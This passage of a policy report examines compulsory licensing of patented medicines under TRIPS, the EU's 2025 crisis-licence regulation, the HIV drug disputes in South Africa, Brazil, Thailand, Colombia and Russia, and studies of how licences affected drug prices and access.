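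The other Canadian attempts failed at an earlier stage. Canada can license a drug for export only if it appears on a schedule to the Patent Act, and listing also allows the regulator to assess it. Dunn and colleagues explain that requests to export the cancer drug imatinib, the flu drug oseltamivir and the COVID-19 vaccine failed to meet this requirement. TRIPS contains no such requirement.

Low use doesn't prove that the system has failed, because countries could often buy the drug more easily from a place where it had no patent. For years that place was usually India, which did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. This option is shrinking as more new drugs are patented there.

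Small orders are also an obstacle. A manufacturer that needs a new licence for each fixed quantity cannot easily spread the cost of setting up production, so reformers have proposed that countries buy jointly. Article 31bis already allows some of this. If at least half the members of a regional trade agreement are least developed countries, a member that makes or imports a drug under a compulsory licence may export it to other developing members with the same health problem. Regional organisations can also notify the WTO on behalf of several countries. Broader reforms would let any group of countries combine their orders under one licence. Dunn and colleagues also want simpler national rules and suggest that rich countries reconsider their decision to opt out as importers. The United States, Japan, Canada and the European Union are among those that have opted out, so they cannot use the system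 to import a drug, even in a pandemic.

### Poorer countries and COVID-19 vaccines

The least developed countries, which the United Nations defines by income and other measures, do not have to enforce drug patents. This exemption runs until at least 1 January 2033, unless a country leaves the group sooner. A separate exemption from most of TRIPS lasts until 1 July 2034. Neither exemption requires payment to patent holders.

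Governments have mostly used the drug exemption to reassure suppliers. Dunn and colleagues count 46 occasions between 2004 and 2009 on which governments invoked it, 34 of them for HIV medicines alone, and none since. They think voluntary licences have reduced the need for it, and governments don't have to report using it. The exemption removes patents only in the country that uses the drug, so if the drug can come only from a factory in a country where it is patented, the maker there still needs permission.

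COVID-19 led to one more exception. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending most intellectual property rights on products for fighting the pandemic. In June 2022, WTO members agreed to a much narrower measure. For five years, developing countries may license patents on COVID-19 vaccines without first negotiating with the owner, and may export any share of the output to other eligible countries. They may also consider humanitarian aims when setting the owner's payment. Vaccines were no longer scarce when members adopted the decision, and they never agreed to extend it to tests and treatments. The decision also let companies keep their manufacturing methods secret.

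### Government use

A ministry that wants a drug for public hospitals can avoid much of this procedure. TRIPS does not require prior negotiation for non-commercial government use, so the ministry can authorise a supplier, run a tender and settle the payment to the patent holder later.

The United States has one of the broadest such powers. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the federal government may use any US patent, or let a contractor use it, without asking or notifying the owner. The owner can sue for compensation but can't get an injunction to stop the use. Many federal contracts include a standard clause giving the government's consent to such use. Around 1960, the US military relied on the law to buy cheap copies of the antibiotic tetracycline from Italy. The law covers only use "by or for" the government, so it fits purchases for soldiers or veterans better than sales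 in ordinary pharmacies.

An Indian court considered whether a high price alone can justify government use. In 2022, a breast cancer patient asked the Kerala High Court for affordable access to ribociclib, a Novartis drug that then cost about 78,469 rupees a month. Prokerala's *Kerala HC urges Centre to examine patent powers for cancer drugs* (2026) reports that she died that September and that the court continued the case. A similar drug, palbociclib, was cheaper because its patent had expired, but medical experts told the court that the two were not interchangeable.

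On 28 September 2026, Justice Harisankar V. Menon ruled that section 100 of India's Patents Act, which covers government use, can apply when a patented medicine "is being sold at an exorbitant price". But he did not order the government to act. Thomas reports in *Government can invoke compulsory licensing under Patents Act to make breast cancer* that the judge called this a policy decision for the central government, which should first collect data on whether patients can afford the drug. Jennath (2026) reports in *Can A.21 Be Invoked To Seek Patented Medicines Be Sold At Lower* that the court issued notice in an appeal against the ruling on 4 December. The judges asked whether patients can rely on Article 21 of India's constitution, which protects the right to life, to demand a lower price for a patented medicine.

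### When data exclusivity blocks a licensed copy

A compulsory licence covers the patent but leaves data exclusivity in place, so the regulator may still be unable to approve the licensed copy. Repeating the originator's trials would be expensive and might mean giving some patients a placebo when doctors already know the drug works.

Natco didn't face this obstacle, because India has no fixed period of data exclusivity, and the Indian regulator had approved Natco's version of sorafenib before the company applied for the compulsory licence. In the European Union, a licence granted soon after a drug's launch might have no effect for years.

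TRIPS protects trial data only for new chemical entities, and only if the data took considerable effort to produce. The fixed periods of data exclusivity come from national laws and trade agreements, not TRIPS, and governments could write an exception into them. Dunn and colleagues recommend that data exclusivity lapse for the licensee whenever a government grants a compulsory licence.

### The European Union's crisis licence

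The EU has partly accepted that argument in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission grant one compulsory licence valid in all member states. Previously, a company making a drug across several countries might have needed a licence from each. The regulation took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*.

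The Commission can use this power only after the EU has formally declared a crisis of a type listed in the regulation, such as a public health emergency. It must also conclude that supplying the product requires the patented invention and that nothing else, including a voluntary agreement, would secure access in time. The patent holder has a right to comment first. Each licence sets a maximum quantity and ends automatically with the crisis. The regulation bans exports, except under a separate EU law that implements the Article 31bis system. A company can now file one application under that law to cover production in several member states.

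The Commission's 2023 proposal would have capped the royalty at 4% of the licensee's revenue, but the final text has no cap. Instead, the Commission must consider the licensee's expected revenue, what the two sides would reasonably have agreed, any public funding for the invention, and how much of its research costs the owner has already recovered. This is fairer to a company that has just spent heavily on trials, but makes it harder for a generic maker to predict what it will owe.

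The regulation neither obliges companies to disclose trade secrets nor suspends data exclusivity. According to its preamble, data exclusivity could prevent a licence from working, and EU pharmaceutical law should lift it for the licensee while the licence lasts. The regulation also doesn't help patients who cannot afford a drug in normal times, who still depend on national licences.

### Does it matter how an invention was made?

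The conditions in Article 31 are the same whether a chemist or an AI system found the drug. TRIPS has special licensing rules for semiconductors and exported medicines, but none based on how an invention was discovered. A government could license zasocitinib or rentosertib on the same grounds as sorafenib if the drug had a valid patent in that country.

A country might be allowed to make licences easier to get for AI-discovered drugs. TRIPS bans discrimination by place of invention, by field of technology and between imported and local products, but it doesn't list how an invention was made. Patent holders would probably argue that a special rule for AI-discovered drugs singles out a field of technology. The requirement to judge each case on its merits would rule out an automatic licence for every such drug.

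The method of discovery could still affect the payment. If AI made a drug much cheaper to find, its owner would recover the research costs sooner, and under the EU's rules that could justify a lower royalty. The saving might be small, however, because the owner would still have to pay for clinical trials.

The EU regulation covers published patent applications as well as granted patents. The owner must refund the royalty if the application fails, but the regulation does not require a refund if a court later invalidates a granted patent, for example because no human conceived the invention. A licensee could then have paid for years for something that anyone was free to use.

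Existing rules may also help with compounds that an AI company patents and never develops. Under Article 31, a country may license an earlier patent to someone whose own patented invention can't be used without it, if the later invention is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. The first owner can demand a licence to the later invention in return. A company that found a valuable new use for an abandoned compound could qualify. In India it could also apply on the ground that nobody was working the patent, as Natco did. But it would still have to pay for the trials, and it might not risk the money without some protection against copies.

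## What happened in the disputes over HIV drugs?

TRIPS allowed compulsory licences from 1995, but governments rarely used them for medicines until the disputes over HIV drugs. Those disputes grew out of a successful treatment that doctors in rich countries began using in 1996, a combination of three antiretroviral drugs. Antiretrovirals stop the virus from multiplying, and patients must take them for life. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by 47% in the first year, according to Kavanagh, Gil Abinader and colleagues, in *Law and Global Governance of Infectious Disease*.

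A year of this treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000. At the end of the 1990s, only about one in a thousand people with HIV in the developing world had the drugs, and more than 8,000 people there died of AIDS every day, according to *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines* ('t Hoen, Kujinga and Boulet, 2018).

### The lawsuit against South Africa

South Africa changed its medicines law in 1997. The disputed clause, section 15C, opened with a broad power to set conditions for the supply of more affordable medicines, and also let the health minister allow parallel imports of patented drugs. Drug companies argued that a minister could use the broader wording to override any patent.

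The industry's trade association and about 40 companies sued in February 1998, and the South African government did not bring the law into force while the case was pending. The United States put South Africa on a watch list of countries that it accused of protecting patents poorly, and it withheld some tariff benefits. Congress also held back some aid until the State Department reported on its efforts to have the clause repealed or suspended.

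American AIDS activists then began interrupting the presidential campaign events of Vice President Al Gore, who had raised the clause with South African leaders. The US government dropped its objections in late 1999. In May 2000, President Clinton ordered officials not to press African countries over HIV drug policies that complied with TRIPS.

The companies continued the case without American support. When the trial opened in March 2001, the judge let the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, take part, so the companies would have to defend their prices in court. It also emerged that the drafters had based the parallel import clause on a text from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. The companies withdrew in April, so no court ruled on the clause. The Doha Declaration settled the point in South Africa's favour seven months later.

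The government's victory did not bring treatment to many South Africans straight away. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government did not approve a national treatment programme until late 2003.

### Cipla's offer

In February 2001, while the South African case was heading for trial, the Indian company Cipla changed the argument about price by offering Médecins Sans Frontières a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year, or about a dollar a day. This was roughly 97% below the lowest price in rich countries.

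Cipla could make the drugs because India, until 2005, granted patents only on the process for making a medicine. An Indian company that found another way to make the same drug could sell it legally. The rule also let Cipla combine all three drugs in a single pill, although three different companies had developed them. Elsewhere, a manufacturer might have needed permission from each company.

The offer showed how little the drugs cost to make and gave health ministers another supplier. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb announced price cuts for Africa within weeks. Students at Yale University, which owned the patent on one of the drugs in Cipla's combination, campaigned for access in poor countries. Yale renegotiated its licence with Bristol-Myers Squibb that year to allow cheap generic versions, according to 't Hoen (2025), in *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies*.

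Many countries still could not buy from Cipla. 't Hoen and colleagues explain that UNICEF and Médecins Sans Frontières could not distribute generics where the drugs had patents, and that two regional patent offices made it easy to obtain patents across much of Africa. Compulsory licences could remove that obstacle, and governments began to use them after the Doha Declaration. Kavanagh and colleagues count 64 requests for compulsory licences between 2004 and 2008. Of these, 53 mostly concerned AIDS drugs, governments led 44, and more than 80% succeeded.

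In South Africa, patients used competition law instead. Hazel Tau and others complained to the Competition Commission in 2002, and it found that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim had abused their dominant positions, partly by charging excessive prices. The Commission asked a tribunal to order compulsory licences. To avoid these, the companies settled before the hearing by agreeing to grant generic makers voluntary licences to supply sub-Saharan Africa.

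### Brazil bargains with a threat

In 1996 Brazil promised free treatment to everyone with HIV, so its health ministry had to pay whatever the drugs cost. State factories copied the older drugs, but Brazil began to recognise patents on medicines in 1997, and newer drugs were expensive.

From 2001, Brazil's health ministry threatened to license a drug unless its owner lowered the price. In August 2001 it announced that it would license nelfinavir, and Roche cut the price by about 40%. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) found that the threats worked best when generic makers were about to sell the same drug. They worked less well for atazanavir, which had no generic version that met World Health Organization standards.

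The United States objected to a different part of Brazil's policy, a law that allowed a compulsory licence if the patent owner had not made the product in Brazil within three years. This resembles the ground that India later used against Bayer. The United States complained to the WTO in 2000 that the rule discriminated against imports, but dropped the case in June 2001 after Brazil promised to give notice before using the rule against an American patent holder. The WTO therefore never decided whether a country may require local production.

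Nunn and colleagues estimate that lower prices for patented drugs saved Brazil $1.2 billion from 2001 to 2005. The estimate assumes that Brazil would otherwise have kept paying the early prices. It probably overstates what the threats achieved, because the companies were also cutting prices in other countries. Brazil also lost about $110 million of the savings by making generics at home for more than the lowest world price. Some of these generics cost two to four times as much as those in other developing countries.

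In May 2007, Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz, a Merck drug, as it had threatened to do. The country had been paying $580 per patient per year. The licence let it import generic efavirenz for $170, according to *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* (Wong, 2020). Brazil's state laboratory did not deliver the drug until 2009, so the country relied on Indian factories until then.

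### Thailand and the cost of retaliation

Thailand also gave free HIV treatment but went further than Brazil. In November 2006 it licensed efavirenz for government use. In January 2007 it added lopinavir/ritonavir, Abbott's HIV combination for patients whose first treatment had stopped working, and the heart drug clopidogrel. A year later it announced licences for several cancer drugs.

| Drug and country | Company's price per patient per year | Later price | What the government did |
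|---|---|---|---|
| Efavirenz, Thailand | $500 | $224 (generic) | Issued a licence |
| Lopinavir/ritonavir, Thailand | $2,200 | $676 (generic) | Issued a licence |
| Efavirenz, Brazil | $580 | $170 (generic) | Issued a licence |
| Lopinavir/ritonavir, Brazil | $3,241 | $1,380 (Abbott) | Threatened a licence |

The figures come from Wong, except for Brazil's earlier efavirenz price, which comes from Nunn and colleagues. Brazil's threat cut Abbott's price by more than half, but Brazil still paid twice as much for lopinavir/ritonavir as Thailand paid for the generic. In return, Brazil avoided much of the retaliation that Thailand faced.

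In March 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to register seven new drugs in Thailand. One was a version of lopinavir/ritonavir that did not need refrigeration, which matters in a hot country. The next month, the United States moved Thailand to a higher level of its patent watch list. It acknowledged that WTO rules allow compulsory licences but complained that Thailand had not been open enough about its decisions. Thailand had no duty to negotiate before government use. But complying with TRIPS could not protect it from such retaliation, since the agreement does not oblige companies to sell their drugs everywhere.

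Abbott faced protests and calls for a boycott. In April, it cut the price of lopinavir/ritonavir from $2,200 to $1,000 in more than 40 countries, including Thailand and Brazil. Thailand's decision therefore probably helped patients in countries that had taken no political risk. Thailand kept its licences, and Wong credits public support at home and abroad with softening the response of Western governments and drug companies.

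### What brought the price down

The price of HIV treatment has fallen by more than 99% since the late 1990s. Most of that fall, in dollars, came with Cipla's offer in 2001, before the wave of compulsory licences. Indian competition therefore explains the first drop better than licensing does. Compulsory licences, and threats to issue them, opened patented markets to Indian drugs and gave other companies a reason to match the new prices.

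Donors then paid for drugs that the poorest countries could not afford even at $350. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, financed by many governments, began work in 2002, and the United States launched its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. PEPFAR at first bought mostly originators' drugs, but switched to generics after the FDA set up a fast review for them in 2004. The World Health Organization had begun checking the quality of generic HIV drugs in 2001, which made it easier for other agencies to buy them. Large, regular orders let generic makers expand and reduce their costs. By about 2006, the lowest reported price for first-line treatment was $142 a year.

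The most widely used HIV drug combination now costs less than $45 a year per person in low- and middle-income countries, according to Kavanagh and colleagues. A decade after generics arrived, originator companies were offering first-line treatment to poorer countries for $1,033 a year. About $8.1 billion in international funding now supports more than 30 million people on treatment. Drugs for 30 million people would cost about $1.4 billion at $45 each, whereas at $1,033 each the entire $8.1 billion would cover fewer than 8 million people, with nothing left for clinics or staff.

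The effect of activism is harder to quantify. 't Hoen credits it with most of the important policy changes, though she took part in the movement she describes. The South African case at least partly supports her view, because the American government changed its position after the protests against Gore, before any court or trade body had ruled.

Kavanagh and colleagues argue that legal pressure, generic factories, voluntary licences and donor money worked because each made the others more effective. They contrast this with COVID-19, when governments relied mainly on buying vaccines for poorer countries from the original makers, and the joint buying programme delivered less than half of what it planned. The comparison gives their argument some support, but vaccines are much harder to copy than pills, so more compulsory licences might not have helped much.

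Most of the poorest countries now get HIV drugs made under voluntary licences, many of them arranged through the Medicines Patent Pool. Companies often leave middle-income countries out of these licences, so recent disputes have moved there.

### Colombia backs down, then tries again

Colombia first considered a compulsory licence for imatinib, a pill that Novartis sells as Glivec for a form of leukaemia. Patients' groups requested the licence in 2014, and an expert committee supported them. Generic versions had already been on sale in Colombia, so supply was not the obstacle.

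Foreign pressure was the obstacle to a compulsory licence in Colombia for imatinib, a Novartis cancer drug. In the spring of 2016, leaked letters from Colombia's embassy in Washington described warnings from American officials and a Senate aide. The diplomats feared that a licence could endanger about $450 million in US aid for Colombia's peace process. Switzerland, where Novartis is based, also objected. In June, the health minister declared access to imatinib to be in the public interest, but he cut its price by about 44% instead of issuing a licence. Colombia had a legal right to issue one, but the savings on one cancer drug were small compared with the aid it might have lost.

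Seven years later, Colombia's government tried again with dolutegravir, which the World Health Organization recommends as part of the first treatment for HIV. ViiV Healthcare, which sells the drug, had let generic makers supply many poorer countries through the Medicines Patent Pool but had excluded Colombia, according to ReliefWeb. Colombia declared the drug to be of public interest in October 2023. On 23 April 2024, it granted its health ministry a licence for government use, the country's first compulsory licence for a medicine.

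The first generic shipment arrived on 13 February 2025, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group that supported the licence. Colombia ordered through the Pan American Health Organization, which buys medicines for many countries in the region. It did not have to find or build a factory because it could buy from generic makers that already supplied much of the world.

Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) cites an official estimate that 30 tablets of the branded drug cost about $141. By August 2025, Colombia had bought nearly 820,000 bottles of generic treatment at an average of $4.97 each, or about $4 million in total. If each bottle holds 30 tablets, that is enough to treat about 67,000 people for a year. The same number of branded packs would have cost about $116 million at the estimated price.

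ViiV and its Japanese partner Shionogi argued that the licence broke the patent rules of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, by not stating clearly how long it would last. The Andean court rejected this argument on 27 April 2026, holding that a licence's length can depend on whether the public health need continues, provided officials can check this objectively. Colombia had also set a final date of 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Andean Court upholds Colombia's compulsory license for HIV treatment* (2026).

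The ruling came one day before the licence and the main patent were due to expire. It matters mostly as a precedent, because the companies' complaint never stopped the imports. Three cases were still pending in Colombian courts in November. Public Citizen's *Colombia wins favorable ruling at the Andean Tribunal* (2026) reports that patents on some combinations containing dolutegravir remain in force.

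A low price has not solved every problem for patients. In November 2026, Colombia's health ministry extended access to a combination pill containing dolutegravir to everyone with HIV in the public insurance system whose doctor considers it suitable (Cabrera, 2026, *MinSalud amplía el acceso al medicamento contra VIH*). Three weeks later, on World AIDS Day, the patients' group Red Somos warned that people were still struggling to get their HIV drugs (Lara, 2026, *7 de cada 10 personas que viven con VIH siguen sin solución*).

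### Russian courts license a rival

In Russia, the recent licences for HIV drugs came from lawsuits by a competitor, not from the health ministry. On 20 October 2026, a court ordered ViiV and Shionogi to grant the Russian company Biokhimik a licence for cabotegravir, which doctors can give as a long-acting injection. The licence covers three patents, applies only in Russia and requires Biokhimik to pay the owners 1.75% of sales, according to ITPCru's *Russian Court Grants Biokhimik a Licence to Manufacture and Supply Cabotegravir* (2026). The owners had a month to appeal.

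In early November, an appeal court also granted Biokhimik a licence for dolutegravir, reversing a lower court's refusal. Biokhimik had first argued that the owners were not supplying enough of the drug. The health ministry answered that it had 9.9 months of stock. Interfax's *Апелляция в РФ обязала ViiV Healthcare заключить с "Промомедом" лицензионный договор* (2026) reports that a factory near Moscow had been making ViiV's version since 2016.

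Biokhimik won on its second argument. It has six patents on ways to make and purify dolutegravir, which it could not use without infringing ViiV's patent. An expert told the appeal court that these methods give a purer drug and waste less raw material, and the court accepted this as an important advance. The licence lasts until ViiV's patent expires in July 2029 and requires Biokhimik to use its own methods and pay a royalty of 1.7%, according to Kommersant's *«Биохимик» получил через суд лицензию на производство долутегравира* (2026).

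Russia had no shortage of dolutegravir, but it paid a high price for it. In 2026 the state spent 8.44 billion roubles on about 162,000 yearly courses, or roughly $630 per patient. Poorer countries pay less than $45 per patient for a year's supply of a pill that combines dolutegravir with two other drugs. But the court's reasoning did not depend on price, and the licence does not require Biokhimik to charge less. If a better manufacturing method is enough to win a licence, many generic makers could qualify by patenting one, and AI may make such methods easier to find.

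Russian courts do not grant every request for a compulsory licence. In July 2026, a Moscow court refused one for risdiplam, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, because a local plant was already making the drug and supplies were stable, according to Kommersant's *Конец эпохи легких лицензий* (2026). By mid-November, there was no confirmation that Biokhimik had begun selling dolutegravir under its licence, according to ITPCru's *Russia* (2026).

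### Four conditions to look for in other products

HIV drugs had several advantages that another product may lack, whether a chemist or an AI system discovered it. The table lists them as questions a health ministry could ask before relying on a compulsory licence.

| Condition | How HIV drugs met it | Question for another product |
|---|---|---|
| The product is easy to copy | Most were pills that chemists could analyse and reproduce | Can another maker win approval for a copy without the originator's know-how or new trials? |
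| Capable makers are free to copy it | Indian companies had the skills, and India had no patents on medicines themselves until 2005 | Are several makers ready to supply it from countries where no patent blocks them, or where they could get a licence? |
| The market is large and buyers can combine their orders | Millions of people needed the same few drugs for life | Would the combined orders repay the cost of starting production? |
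| Someone can pay for the copies | Donors paid for most treatment in the poorest countries | Who will pay for the generic version, and for how many years? |

A product may not need to meet all four conditions in every country. Thailand and Brazil paid for their own drugs, so outside money mattered mainly in poorer countries. Colombia's order for dolutegravir was small by world standards, but sales elsewhere had already paid for the factories. The second condition is harder to meet than it was in 2001, because an Indian manufacturer will need a domestic licence for any AI-discovered drug patented in India.

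Even a product that meets all four conditions can stay expensive if the government is afraid to act, as Colombia's experience with imatinib shows. A ministry would also need to consider what the patent holder and its home government could withhold in response. For some AI discoveries, this could include access to the AI systems, if the same company or country controls both.

Among the leading AI drug candidates, rentosertib is a pill and should be fairly easy to copy, but the lung disease it treats is much rarer than HIV, so orders might be small. GB-0895 could have a larger market because asthma is common. But it is an antibody, so a company would also need know-how to copy it.

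## Did compulsory licences lower prices and reach more patients?

HIV drugs became cheaper even in countries that never issued a compulsory licence, so a price cut after a licence does not prove that the licence caused it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the licence, and few have tried. In *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022) found 91 quantitative studies on that question. Only 12 were about compulsory licences, and several of those only count licences or forecast their effects.

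### HIV drugs in 11 countries

The most careful estimate comes from *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, which covers 21 HIV drugs from 2002 to 2022. It compares 11 countries that licensed at least one of these drugs with 61 that did not, using quarterly sales and list prices from the data company IQVIA.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a drug's price falls from $10 to $6 in a country that licenses it, and from $10 to $8 in countries that do not. The $2 fall elsewhere is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the licence is the other $2. This works if prices in both groups would have moved in parallel without the licence. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand. Here they mostly did, with no clear difference in sales in 28 of the 31 periods tested before the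 licences, and none in prices in 29.

After a licence, sales rose by 0.21 standard deviations and prices fell by 0.19, relative to the countries without one. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, so these are moderate changes, though they do not translate directly into percentages. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.38 for the rise in sales and 0.02 to 0.36 for the fall in prices. Sales grew slowly, reaching about 0.4 standard deviations above the expected level after eight years. One likely reason is that health systems needed time to approve the generics, organise supplies and find staff.

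Thailand accounts for 20 of the 39 licences in the study. Sales there rose by 0.36 standard deviations, but the fall in prices was not statistically significant. In the other countries, sales rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, and the confidence interval includes zero. The study counts each combination of a country and a drug as one licence. Thailand's licences of 2006 to 2008 covered just two HIV products, so the 20 Thai entries do not seem to be 20 separate decisions, and the result is probably based on fewer than 39 independent events.

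Two of the other licences were never likely to lower prices at home. Dunn and colleagues record that Canada's only licence for HIV drugs was the one for export to Rwanda, and that Germany's kept raltegravir on sale during a patent lawsuit. The study's estimates of potential savings, $61 million for Canada and $121 million for Germany, are therefore not believable, because it applies the average price effect everywhere.

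The true effect on prices could be larger than the estimate. The sales data leave out central government tenders and donor purchases, through which many countries buy their cheapest generics. The method also assumes that a licence in one country doesn't affect prices in others, but Abbott cut the price of lopinavir/ritonavir in more than 40 countries after Thailand licensed it. Tenni and colleagues also cite a Brazilian study that links a lower price in Brazil to licences elsewhere. If prices also fall in the comparison countries, the method underestimates the licence's effect.

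The effect on sales could be overstated, however. Governments chose when to issue licences, and some may have done so just as they were expanding HIV treatment for other reasons.

### What threats achieved

An attempt to issue a compulsory licence can also lower prices even if the licence never takes effect. Dunn and colleagues looked for every attempt involving a medicine from 2001 to 2024, counting licences that governments issued, announced they intended to issue, or were formally asked to issue. They found 149. Governments carried out 91 (61%) and did not carry out 49, while nine were still pending. Twenty-three of the 49 ended with an offer from the patent holder: 14 discounts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. About three quarters of attempts therefore led to a licence or a concession.

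This count suggests that threats often work, but it does not show how much they achieve. It has no comparison group of similar drugs that nobody threatened to license, and companies also cut prices for other reasons, such as a new competitor. It treats small and large discounts the same, and it records whether a government issued a licence but not whether anyone bought the drug under it. On the other hand, it misses private threats and price cuts that companies made early to avoid a formal request.

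Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues (2011) report in *Government use licenses in Thailand* that the country's health ministry invited the owners of the seven drugs it had licensed to price them within 5% of the generic versions. All of them offered discounts or other access programmes, but none of the discounts met that target. The ministry suspended only the licence for the cancer drug imatinib, because Novartis agreed to supply it free to patients with a household income below 1.7 million baht a year. Two of the paper's four writers had worked on the policy, so they were not neutral.

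Governments carried out 69.9% of attempts at compulsory licensing in 2001–2016, but 33.3% in 2017–2024. A quarter of the recent cases are still pending, and excluding them raises the recent rate to about 44%. Rich countries' share of cases rose from 15% in 2005–2014 to 54% in 2015–2024, and they carry out a smaller share of their cases than developing countries do. Many recent requests come from patients' groups seeking expensive drugs for cancer or rare diseases. Over the whole period, campaigns by such groups produced 32 requests. Governments granted three, and another eight ended in a discount or donation.

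Part of the decline may also be because old failures are hard to find. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) gave an earlier count of 100 compulsory licences and attempts for 2001–2016, of which governments carried out 81. The newer count has 113 for the same years but about 79 carried out, so the net additions were all failed attempts. If more old failures are still missing, the early success rate was lower than it looks.

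It is unclear whether threats of compulsory licensing have become weaker. Companies might be settling before anyone makes a formal request, or they might have stopped believing that rich countries will issue a licence.

### Cheaper than before, but not the cheapest

A compulsory licence can lower a drug's price and still leave a country paying more than it would by buying the drug internationally. Beall and colleagues (2015), in *Compulsory licensing often did not produce lower prices for antiretrovirals*, compared prices in 30 cases of compulsory licensing with 673 purchases of the same HIV drugs through international channels such as the Global Fund and UNICEF. In 19 of the 30 cases, the licensed price was higher than the median international price, often by more than 25%. Licences gave especially poor value when low-income countries used them to make the drugs locally.

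This is consistent with the evidence that licences lower prices, because the two studies make different comparisons. One estimates how much lower a country's price was than it would have been without a licence, and the other compares the licensed price with what international buyers were paying.

Suppose a country licenses the invented drug and a small local factory makes it for $150 a course. Leaving royalties aside, the price falls by 73%, from $550 to $150, and the number of patients rises from 450,000 to 850,000 a year. A large foreign generic maker could have supplied the drug for $100, and 900,000 people a year would have bought it. Local production still achieves most of the gain in access, but patients or their insurers pay $42.5 million a year more than they would for the same number of imported courses. A government might accept that cost to build up its own industry, but it should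 not count the money as spending on access.

The comparison with international purchasing does not show whether compulsory licences lowered prices, because it does not estimate what each country would have paid without one. Where a drug is patented, a country often needs a licence before it can buy generics through international channels. *5 Reasons to Reject Compulsory Licensing*, an advocacy page from IP Progress, nevertheless cites the comparison as evidence that compulsory licensing "does not reduce medicine prices".

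Colombia used its licence for dolutegravir to buy the drug through an international channel, and the price fell by about 97%, according to *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* by Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues (2026). Their organisation defended the licence in court and so is not a neutral source, but official purchase figures show a similar fall. Beall and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence against making drugs in small local factories than against licences.

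### Thailand's forecasts

Thailand has studied its own licences more closely than any other country, but its best-known figures are mostly forecasts. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues, 2011) estimated that over five years the seven licences would give 84,158 more patients access to the drugs. These patients would gain 12,493 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. The paper valued each of these years at Thailand's economic output per person, allowed for the change in health spending, and estimated a net benefit of $132.4 million. About half of this came from the HIV drug efavirenz.

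The researchers collected data up to September 2008, before any generic versions of the cancer drugs had arrived. They assumed that imports would begin in January 2009 and that every cancer patient would have access from then on, which they acknowledge probably overstates the benefit.

The estimated benefit also depends on which treatment patients are assumed to have received otherwise. Docetaxel for lung cancer accounts for $25.7 million of the benefit, although the study gives it no health advantage over pemetrexed, the assumed alternative. The whole gain comes from the price difference between pemetrexed, at $5,470 a year, and docetaxel, at $188. In a later thesis, one of the researchers instead assumed that lung cancer patients without docetaxel would have had only supportive care.

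Mohara, Yamabhai and colleagues, in *Impact of the Introduction of Government Use Licenses on the Drug Expenditure*, also used a model, and estimated the saving to the Thai government at about $370 million over five years. Their figure is larger than the other estimate partly because it measures a different saving, which is how much less the government would spend by using generics instead of the original brands.

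Yamabhai and colleagues also looked for economic damage. In July 2007, the United States withdrew duty-free access for three Thai products, which many in Thailand saw as a response to the licences. Over the following year, exports of these products to the United States fell by $388 million, while exports to the rest of the world rose by $521 million. Jewellery produced most of the increase and television exports fell everywhere, so the totals do not show that the measure was harmless. The researchers say that too many other things affect exports for them to isolate the effect of the licences.

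### What Thailand bought

The best source on observed results is Mohara's 2017 thesis, *Implementation of Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals in Thailand*, which covers government purchases of five of the licensed drugs from 2007 to 2014.

| Drug | Generic suppliers | Generic price per dose | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efavirenz (HIV) | Five Indian companies | Fell from 28 to 5 baht, 2007–2014 | No shortage |
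| Lopinavir/ritonavir (HIV) | An Indian company, then also Thailand's state drug maker | Fell from 18 to 13 baht, 2008–2012 | No shortage |
| Clopidogrel (heart disease and stroke) | Few | About 1 baht | Quality recall; shortage in 2013–2014 |
| Docetaxel (cancer) | Few | Rose from 557 to 981 baht, 2009–2014 | Late deliveries, 2010–2013 |
| Letrozole (cancer) | Few | Rose from 6 to 12 baht, 2010–2014 | Late deliveries, 2010–2012 |

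The same government issued the same kind of licence for all five drugs, but only the two HIV drugs became steadily cheaper without running short. When clopidogrel ran out, the state purchasing agency had to buy it elsewhere at 15 baht a tablet. Even so, the cancer drugs show that a licence can be worthwhile with few suppliers. Generic letrozole doubled in price to 12 baht, but this was still far less than the 159 baht the brand cost before its maker offered a discount.

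A cheap generic also saves nothing if doctors do not prescribe it. Thailand's insurance scheme for civil servants continued to pay for the original brands, and in 2014 the licensed generics made up only 45% of the efavirenz and 14% of the clopidogrel that it covered. Mohara estimates that this preference for brands cost $119 million from 2012 to 2014, nearly all of it for clopidogrel. The supply shortages cost only $5.9 million. Mohara attributes the preference to doctors' doubts about the quality of the generics, which the clopidogrel recall is unlikely to have eased.

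More patients received each of the five drugs after the licences. For efavirenz, lopinavir/ritonavir and clopidogrel, patient numbers exceeded the government's deliberately low forecasts. The cancer drugs at first reached fewer patients than forecast, partly because only the most specialised hospitals could prescribe them until 2011.

It is hard to say how many of these patients were treated because of the licences, since there is no comparison group. Thailand had committed to universal HIV treatment in 2003, so the number of HIV patients on treatment would probably have grown without the licences, though more slowly. The thesis also estimates that the five drugs will save $1.7 billion in treatment costs over patients' lifetimes. This figure combines real patient numbers with modelled costs, and it may count some people more than once because the records give yearly totals and do not track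 individuals.

### The licence or the supplier

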